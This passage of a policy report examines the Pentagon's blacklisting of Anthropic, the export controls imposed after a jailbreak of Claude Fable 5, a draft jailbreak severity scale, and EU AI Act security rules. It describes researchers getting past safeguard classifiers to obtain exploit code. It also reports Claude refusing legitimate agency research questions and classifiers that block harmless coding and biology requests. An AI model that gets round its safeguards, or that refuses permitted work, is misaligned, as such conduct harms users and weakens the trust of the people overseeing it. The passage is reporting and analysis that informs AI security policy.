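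AI executives differ on how seriously antitrust law hinders cooperation on safety. Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) found that most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would show companies which discussions officials consider legally safe, but it would not stop private customers from suing. The antitrust protection in the 2015 information-sharing law also would not cover an agreement to delay a model until its defences are ready.

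## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The agreements described so far carried no penalty for a company that refused. In early 2026 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, penalised a refusal by blacklisting Anthropic as a risk to national security. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that kill without human control. The demand did not concern protecting model weights or preventing jailbreaks, so the dispute is poor evidence on whether security rules work, but it is better evidence on how pressure affects a government's relationship with a company, especially when the government is also a customer.

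### The demand and the refusal

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The terms had always prohibited the two disputed uses, and the Pentagon had not treated those prohibitions as a security risk before the dispute.

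In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's platform for AI tools. Officials asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put a similar clause in all its AI contracts, so an exception for Anthropic would have broken a general policy.

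Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself. Anthropic also thought that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept Anthropic's terms.

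### The government's reasons

The Pentagon mainly argued that the military, acting within the law, decides how to fight, and that a supplier should have no veto. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, defends this view. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) raises the concern that commanders face uncertainty when the maker of a critical tool keeps control over lawful military uses.

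Officials also cited specific events. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had proposed in December that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at another agency.

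Anthropic had answers to the last two. Before the blacklisting, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation. The refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A commander could still reasonably worry about a supplier whose staff raise questions during a war, even if the company later withdraws them.

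The government's technical argument changed during the litigation. Michael first warned that Anthropic might alter or switch off Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic showed that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government dropped that claim. It then argued that Anthropic could train hidden restrictions into the next version. The Pentagon tests each version before using it, but tests can miss hidden behaviour in any supplier's models. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other model whose workings people cannot inspect, which left distrust of Anthropic as its remaining argument.

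These reasons make a good case for buying from someone else. The government went much further.

### Two threats and a blacklisting

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions.

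Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, thought the threats contradicted each other because one implied that Anthropic was dangerous and the other that it was essential. A supplier can be both, since an unreliable tool does the most harm where the military depends on it. But if the Pentagon feared sabotage, forcing Anthropic to keep supplying Claude would have been an odd response.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defence.

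The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two laws that let officials exclude risky technology from government purchases. By then, the Treasury and the State Department had cut ties with Anthropic, and the National Nuclear Security Administration had issued it stop-work orders. That agency also tests Claude for nuclear risks, so if the orders covered the tests, a dispute over contract terms interrupted work that both sides considered important for security.

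More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. The company estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and billions of dollars in 2026.

The obvious middle step on Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid was to end the contract, and Anthropic had offered to make that easy. Hegseth instead threatened to cut off the company's business with every military contractor, a penalty the law did not authorise.

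### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued on 9 March in both California and Washington, because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. The laws also define a supply-chain risk differently.

| | Section 3252 of defence law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or subvert a national security system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" an information technology product |
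| Does the law require a hostile motive? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Designation illegal, 27 August 2026 | Designation legal, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them in August. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, which Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth had announced the decision. The law required the government to explain what milder measures officials had considered, but the memorandum did not do so. Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

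In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit did not dispute Lin's reading of the older law. But Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the question under the 2018 act was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Training Claude to refuse some tasks counted as manipulating it, even if Anthropic meant well. The majority also accepted that Hegseth could choose a complete break over a slow review of each system that used Claude, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

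The courts disagreed about motive. In his memorandum, Michael complained about both Anthropic's contract terms and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The majority in Washington thought the contract dispute was the reason for the designation, since the Pentagon had tolerated years of Anthropic's advocacy and continued to seek its business. Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the continuing negotiations. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". Lin did not believe that an official who feared sabotage would have written that.

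Lin has the stronger evidence on why the punishment was so broad. A dispute over terms explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why Hegseth would forbid a contractor to use it for unrelated civilian work. The D.C. court did not have to justify that wider ban, because its ruling concerned only the exclusion from defence work.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the 2018 act to cover hostile or deceptive conduct, not a company openly building in safety limits. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her view that a contractor must now "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

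The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the order to the rest of the government remains blocked. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

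### What rivals and their employees did

Anthropic did not give in to the threats, but the Pentagon had other suppliers. Google, OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to provide models for GenAI.mil, and Hegseth told Anthropic that other companies had never raised its concerns. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI made a deal to supply the Pentagon. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy", according to *From oversight to coercion*, a Miami Herald essay by the philosopher Michael Gregory.

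Gregory sees a prisoner's dilemma among the companies, because any company that limits military use on its own loses contracts to the others. OpenAI said its deal included safeguards, which Amodei dismissed in a memo to staff as "safety theater". The speed of the deal still supports Gregory's main point, because the Pentagon lost little bargaining power when Anthropic refused and a competitor was ready to sign.

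Employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it in Washington in a personal capacity, and 38 people from major AI companies told the California court that the measures would discourage professional debate about AI's dangers. Former judges, retired military officers and national security officials also supported Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit lists only one outside brief for the government, from Thayer. People choose whether to file such briefs, so the imbalance isn't reliable evidence of expert opinion as a whole. But some specialists of the kind the government depends on for information and recruits were willing to oppose it publicly in support of their employers' competitor.

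Trade associations for government contractors reported terminated contracts and frozen partnerships. Their members feared that officials could do the same to them without first making any findings.

### Whether cooperation survived

Anthropic kept working with the government. Before it announced its hacking-capable model Mythos on 7 April, it briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access. Amodei met White House officials on 17 April, and they discussed working together. According to news reports from that time, the NSA had begun using Mythos, even though the Defense Department, which the NSA is part of, was in court defending its claim that Anthropic threatened national security.

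The blacklisting did not end AI developers' cooperation with the government. Three other developers signed the new testing agreements with CAISI in May, and Anthropic itself signed the White House accord in September.

This is weaker evidence of trust than it seems. Anthropic announced Mythos twelve days after Lin suspended the measures, so it was cooperating under a court's protection. It also wanted to win back customers, and cooperating strengthened its case, because Lin cited the Mythos talks as a reason to doubt that officials feared the company. The other developers may have signed agreements because they trusted CAISI or because they had seen what happened to Anthropic. Signed agreements and official briefings also do not show whether engineers have become slower to call a government specialist when they notice something odd.

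Gregory argues more broadly that a government can use powers meant for safety and security to make companies obey. Hegseth's use of the 2018 act gives this some support, because Congress passed the act to keep dangerous technology out of government systems and he used it to settle a disagreement over contract terms. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review warn that the majority's reading could cover ordinary features, such as a software company's ability to send out updates. TSA requires pipeline operators to install security updates promptly, so one agency could treat updates as a danger while another considers them basic protection.

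The case also gives companies a reason to say less about their models. The D.C. Circuit relied on Anthropic's own account of how it trains restrictions into Claude. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a Trump-aligned think tank later cited the company's warnings about the dangers of advanced AI when it urged the full court not to rehear the case. A developer reading these documents might still report a software flaw, which officials can help it fix, but hesitate to describe when its model refuses orders. Officials need to know about those refusals to judge whether a model is safe to use.

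The most likely damage is therefore that companies will be less willing to open their training methods to the Pentagon, even for a genuine check against sabotage, because the findings could justify excluding them. A general loss of trust is less likely, since companies still have good reasons to share new models and warnings about attacks. Congress could reduce the fear of exclusion by limiting the 2018 act to hostile or deceptive conduct, which is how Henderson reads it. Officials would then need ordinary contract powers to drop an honest but unreliable supplier, and Lin's ruling allows them to use those powers.

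## Export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

After the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic over contract terms, the company clashed with the government again, this time over security. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to bar foreigners from using two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon told officials about a jailbreak in one of them. Anthropic took both models offline worldwide. The department withdrew its order 18 days later.

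### A launch after weeks of mistrust

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 can find and exploit software weaknesses better than all but the most skilled human experts, so Anthropic gave it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing. It released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had doubled the number of researchers and engineers on these safeguards in the month before the launch. It also set the classifiers to refuse many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

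Anthropic had told government officials about the release several times beforehand, and they had not objected, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Government testers had also helped attack Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

Some officials already distrusted Anthropic because of how it had shared the earlier Mythos model. The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, a reprinted Washington Post story, says officials had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive the model. They then learned that about 50 more already had access, and officials say Anthropic took days to name them. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Anthropic quickly ended its access, and a person close to Anthropic denied that it had withheld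 the name. Officials at the Defense Department, the CIA and the NSA wanted export controls even then, but others thought this too drastic.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

That week, Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a way past its safeguards. They got the model to identify several software weaknesses and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a White House call about something else, and officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model. Politico's source instead said that Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback (Hindustan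 Times, *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

The White House asked the NSA to review the finding. The agency replied that Fable 5's guardrails could be removed, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). On Friday, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls with senior officials, including Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

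Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone.

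| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13 June | David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, publicly accused Anthropic of refusing to fix the jailbreak |
| 14 June | Senior technical staff from Anthropic arrived in Washington |
| 16 June | The talks ended without a deal, and Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter |
| 18 June | Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal, including a joint way to judge future jailbreaks |
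| 23 June | An Anthropic customer sued the government |
| 26 June | Lutnick let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 stayed offline |
| 30 June | Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned worldwide |

### Whether Anthropic refused to fix the jailbreak

The two sides still disagree about what happened on that Friday afternoon.

| | Administration officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
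|---|---|---|
| When talks began | Early on Friday, and they lasted for hours | First contact came around noon |
| What officials asked for | Fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model | Withdraw both models within 90 minutes |
| What evidence they gave | Findings that the NSA had reviewed | No details in the first call |
| How Anthropic responded | It brushed off the concern and refused | It asked for information and never refused a fix |

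Sacks said that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*). Another official blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A third called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours" (IAPP, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*).

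Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), which relies heavily on officials, gives a milder account than Sacks's. In this account, officials urged Anthropic to remove the model voluntarily and work with them on the weaknesses. Amodei asked for more time and information but did not promise to remove it, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

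Anthropic therefore probably declined to withdraw Fable 5 immediately, but there is little evidence that it refused to repair the model. It could hardly have repaired it properly in 90 minutes, since the new classifier took until the end of the month. An official who wanted the model offline that afternoon could take a request for more time as a refusal, while Anthropic could truthfully say that it had never refused to fix anything.

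In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down voluntarily, although he considered the jailbreak trivial, because the White House must be able to demand this in an emergency. A pause of a few days would certainly have been less disruptive than 18 days offline. But it would also have shown that officials could get a product removed with a phone call, without sharing their evidence.

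### How serious the jailbreak was

Sacks said the jailbreak gave users "the operability of a cyber weapon", while Anthropic called it narrow. When the company later reran the tests on other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same weaknesses. Every model Anthropic tried, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. If these results are right, keeping foreigners away from Fable 5 would not have kept this particular ability from Chinese hackers.

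Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and sided with Anthropic. "It's not a jailbreak," she wrote, arguing that the researchers had used the model as defenders need to use it (Ma (2026), in *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*). Anthropic had chosen to show her the report, so she was not a randomly selected judge, but she was staking her own reputation. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated, though most of them cannot have read the report.

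CAISI's opinion should carry more weight because CAISI is part of the department that imposed the controls. Anthropic says the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic is the only public source for this, because officials had told CAISI that month to stop publishing.

The government has not published its evidence. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the model's full hacking abilities, which would be far worse than what Anthropic describes. The NSA may also have found that the same approach worked on more dangerous tasks. Without the government's evidence, Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is more convincing, but outsiders cannot rule out that the NSA knew of something worse.

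The dispute over who had received Mythos is a better explanation than the jailbreak for why the letter covered Mythos 5. That model had fewer safeguards to begin with, and only approved partners could use it, so a way past Fable 5's classifiers did not make it more dangerous. A White House official told the Washington Post that the controls would end once Anthropic had accounted for every recipient and strengthened Fable 5. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* adds that officials feared a Chinese organisation had already gained access to Mythos.

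### An export law applied to a chatbot

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Such letters are confidential and take effect at once, without public comment. Commerce had regularly sent them to makers of chips and chip-making equipment to stop sales to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but it had never used one to cut off all foreigners.

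The letter cited two powers. A 2018 law lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for that concern. But the concern does not readily explain why the controls also cut off Canadians.

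Lawyers also doubted that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. A user sends a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's computers. In published opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. (Congress does sometimes confirm a power that an agency already has.)

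Commerce could argue that access to a model amounts to a transfer because users can extract its abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument a stretch. Under export rules, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States is not an export, even though a skilled person can reverse-engineer its source code. The rules' exemption for software that is already widely available might also have covered Fable 5.

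*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) was more sympathetic to the government and called the legal framework "facially plausible". One possible defence was that dangerous answers count as controlled technology, because the rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items. But Rozenshtein wrote the day before the letter became public. The letter covered the models themselves and did not mention particular answers, which makes that defence harder. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground".

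Legion LegalTech, a customer, challenged the controls in court but dropped its case after they ended, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No court settled whether the controls were legal, so Commerce can try to impose them again.

Anthropic complied with the order in under five hours despite its doubtful legal basis, because the company faced criminal penalties that evening. A doubtful legal basis had weakened EPA's water memorandum because the memorandum gave state inspectors years to reach water utilities, so the utilities could wait for a judge to rule.

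### What Anthropic agreed to

In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick mentions three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic published a longer list, which it describes as a mix of existing work and new proposals, but it doesn't mark which items are new.

| Commitment | New, or already offered? | Likely effect on security |
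|---|---|---|
| Block the technique Amazon reported | New, though Anthropic says it never refused | Small. The new classifier stops it more than 99 per cent of the time, but other models can do the same work |
| Give officials early access to models and safeguards | Mostly an expansion. Officials had tested Anthropic's models for nearly two years | Probably useful, because earlier government tests exposed real faults |
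| Tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and misuse | Partly new. Officials will also see Anthropic's reports on misuse before publication | Possibly the largest, if Anthropic reports flaws that nobody else has found |
| Join the government's clearinghouse for software weaknesses | New, but the June executive order had only just created it | Helps to repair other software, not to protect Claude |
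| Provide staff and computing power for joint research | Larger than before, with no amounts given | Useful to agencies that are short of both |
| Work towards a shared voluntary standard | Similar to what the executive order already envisaged | None until other developers adopt one |
| Detect and address security risks | Already its stated practice | None by itself |

The settlement did more to inform officials than to improve security. The published items do not limit how many partners may receive Mythos. Nor do they require Anthropic to guard its model weights better, although officials had worried about Chinese access. The exact terms are secret, so Commerce may have obtained such promises privately. According to press accounts, officials had also wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass. They did not get them, and many specialists think no developer could build them.

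Lutnick kept the right to bring back the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or "should circumstances change". Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and offers no hearing or appeal. The firm had represented Legion in the lawsuit, but its description of the letter is accurate. Lutnick's public explanation was no more precise. He wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026), but a company cannot easily tell when it has met that test.

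### Who bore the costs

Anthropic already blocked its models in hostile countries, so the letter's added burden fell on allies and on foreigners living in the United States. The worldwide shutdown extended that burden to Americans. Legion lost a tool it used in its business. Some companies' products automatically called Anthropic's newest model, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised clients to find every such connection and reroute it.

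The defenders in Project Glasswing lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick restored access for certain US organisations that run or protect critical infrastructure, including their foreign staff. He wrote that the work with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress", according to Fortune (2026). Partners outside the United States still had no access when the controls ended on 30 June.

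The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models they were building. Rozenshtein noted that such a rule could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. The June 26 letter restored the foreign employees' access to Mythos 5.

Customers abroad learned that Washington could switch off an American model overnight. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) warns international companies that they may lose tools their work depends on. Chinese developers made the same point in their marketing. Within a day of the shutdown, Zhipu AI announced a new model that anyone could download, with no regional restrictions, and its shares closed 33 per cent higher the following Monday (*Investor and Informant*, from the newsletter aicentral). The rise reflects what investors expected and doesn't measure how many customers switched. Still, Washington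 cannot recall a model whose weights are public, so such models appeal to anyone who fears another shutdown.

Some problems continued after Fable 5 came back. The new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and Fable 5 then passes them to an older model. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users soon complained about restricted coding and refusals of basic biology questions. Anthropic promised to reduce the mistakes.

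### OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to launch its GPT-5.6 models while its competitor's were offline. It showed the government what GPT-5.6 could do and, at the government's request, released the models on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called the limited release a "short-term step" and released the models more widely in July.

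An official had told Axios in June that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. Another person familiar with the events concluded that "companies will not screw with the White House."

The staged release was much less disruptive than the recall of Fable 5 because customers had not yet built anything on GPT-5.6. Officials could also raise concerns before the public depended on the model. Whether the staged release made GPT-5.6 safer is unknown, because neither side has said what the review found or what OpenAI changed. Sam Altman said a company now needs to be confident in its safety claims "because otherwise the world is going to get uncomfortable very fast".

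### A scale for jailbreaks

In June the government and Anthropic had no common way to rate the severity of a jailbreak, although security specialists have long scored ordinary software flaws on a shared scale. After the controls ended, Anthropic published an early draft of a similar scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. It was developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The levels run from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

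| What the scale measures | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers well beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into a working attack takes little effort |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find |

The scores add up to a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but never lower. Capability gain comes first, and if it is zero, the jailbreak stays at level 0 regardless of its other scores. The draft gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe before anyone else could find the flaw, but it would score 0 today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

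In Anthropic's tests, weaker models could do everything in the report, so Amazon's finding would also score 0. That score may be right, but Anthropic was helping to write a scale on which its own incident would hardly count. An independent tester would need to score the finding before officials could rely on the result.

Because the scale measures jailbreaks against existing tools, if one developer releases a capable model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of every other model are rated less severe, even though the world has become more dangerous. Officials can use the scale to help decide whether to recall one model, but not to judge whether the general level of risk is acceptable.

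### Reporting flaws after June

The scale gives testers a reason to keep their findings private, because a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores 0 for discoverability. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned at the time that the events of June might make laboratories less willing to talk to the government about possible weaknesses, according to Ma. Anthropic had given officials early access to Mythos and publicly stressed its dangers, and the government then used those dangers as a reason to restrict it.

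Companies now also have to consider what happens when they report someone else's flaw. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, rents it computers, resells its models and offers competing ones. It told Anthropic about the flaw first, as security researchers normally do, and Jassy may not have expected a ban. One Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues joked about having "snitched". A tester on good terms with a developer might hesitate to tell officials next time. Competitors with worse motives have also learned that one phone call can help take a rival's product off the market.

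So far there is little sign that reporting has collapsed. Amazon joined Anthropic in drafting the severity scale. Anthropic opened a programme for outside researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5, and later in 2026 it disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. But published reports cannot show how many findings companies withheld, and no agency counts reports from one company about another's model.

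The settlement could also discourage the reports it requires. Anthropic must tell officials about malicious activity, but officials may restore the controls if circumstances change, and a serious report could count as such a change. As in the earlier worked example, the company would have more reason to report a problem if officials promised not to punish it for one it had reported and was already fixing.

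### Could talks have achieved the same?

Supporters of pressure can point to how quickly Anthropic acted. Officials had argued with the company for weeks about who had access to Mythos. Within 18 days of the letter, Anthropic had a new classifier, a longer list of commitments and a plan to share jailbreak findings. It considered the flaw minor, so without the threat it would probably have given the fix less priority.

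Talks about the jailbreak had lasted only one afternoon, so they had hardly failed. Anthropic had quickly cut off the South Korean company's access after a simple request. Most of what Anthropic promised in June extended existing arrangements. The letter took Fable 5 offline that evening, its one clear achievement beyond what talks had done, but Anthropic's tests suggest that this prevented little harm. Pressure got officials faster action and more access, but it placed a heavy burden on people who had nothing to do with the dispute.

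A source familiar with the dispute told Axios that an agreed standard might have made the letter unnecessary. With a scale and a trusted tester, CAISI could have checked on Friday whether other models did the same things, and officials would have had less reason to demand a withdrawal in 90 minutes. Both sides began work on such a standard during the shutdown, which suggests that they also saw it was missing.

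But a standard would not have settled who should have Mythos. Three agencies had wanted export controls before Fable 5 existed, and they distrusted Anthropic because of its partner list, which no jailbreak score measures. If the Amazon report had scored 0, their officials might have looked for another reason to act. The officials also lacked a legal power between a phone call and a worldwide ban, such as an order to restrict one function for a week while testers examined it. Anthropic had said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law, so it might have accepted such a narrow order without contesting it.

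## The European Union, with fines behind a negotiated code

The American officials who wanted Claude Fable 5 offline had no legal step between a phone call and a worldwide ban, but the European Union has several. Its AI Act sets binding duties for companies that sell general-purpose AI models in Europe. A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted with companies and others, is one accepted way to meet those duties. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the duties through its AI Office. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine companies a year later.

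### Security duties in the Act and the code

The Act sets its strictest rules for the most advanced models, which it describes as carrying "systemic risk". According to CSET, their developers must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against hackers and physical intruders.

A developer also needs to know how much protection is enough. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has each company first set a security goal, which names the attackers its defences should stop. The company then adopts the measures on the code's list, or finds others that achieve the same objectives.

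| Objective | Measure on the code's list |
|---|---|
| Account for every copy of the weights | A secure register of all devices and places that hold them |
| Stop copying to outside devices | Access controls, with an alert if someone tries |
| Protect stored weights | Encryption of at least 256-bit strength |
| Make theft through a legitimate connection harder | Limits on how fast data can leave |
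| Reduce the risk from insiders | Background checks on staff and contractors who can reach unreleased weights |

Sahin and colleagues suggested a similar approach for the American power grid, in which the result would be binding and the detailed steps optional. The code also exempts any model less capable than one anybody can download, since a thief would gain little from stealing it.

The main weakness is that each company chooses its own goal. The goal must cover insiders, outside attackers who do not work for a state, and "other expected threat actors". The list does not name foreign intelligence services, so a company could leave them out by claiming not to expect them. A leading developer would struggle to defend that claim, but the listed measures are still closer to RAND's level 3 than to level 4 because they do not include isolated storage.

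A company must describe its security goal and defences to the AI Office by the time a model goes on sale. It may redact only what its own country's national security laws require. This gives European officials an account of how the company guards its weights, a subject that CAISI's testing agreements do not mention. Officials must still trust much of that account, because the code calls for regular outside security reviews only if the company's own expertise is inadequate.

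The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report, with an analysis of the cause, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

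Theft of model weights counts as a cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt, which is not the case under California's law, but a company can report a theft only if it notices it. Companies don't have to file an incident report for a weakness that nobody has exploited. However, they must describe the limits of their safeguards in their report on each model, so officials may learn of some weaknesses before anyone exploits them.

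### Who signed, and what they gained

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. The Commission has already accepted the code as adequate, so signatories do not have to persuade officials that their methods are adequate in principle. A signatory can also deliver its full report on a new model up to 15 business days late if it sends a shorter one first and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

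CSET says regulators will assume that a company following the code complies with the Act. But under the code's terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a company that signs can still be penalized.

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Kroet (2025) reported about 26 early signatories, and the Commission notes that its list may be incomplete. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it made the same security promises as the others but must show in other ways that it meets the rules on copyright and transparency.

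Meta refused to sign the code. Both Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had called it unworkable before the final text appeared, according to The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025). More than 45 companies, including Mistral, asked the Commission to delay the Act by two years, complaining that the rules were unclear and that the code went further than the law. The Commission refused, and Google and Mistral signed the code anyway.

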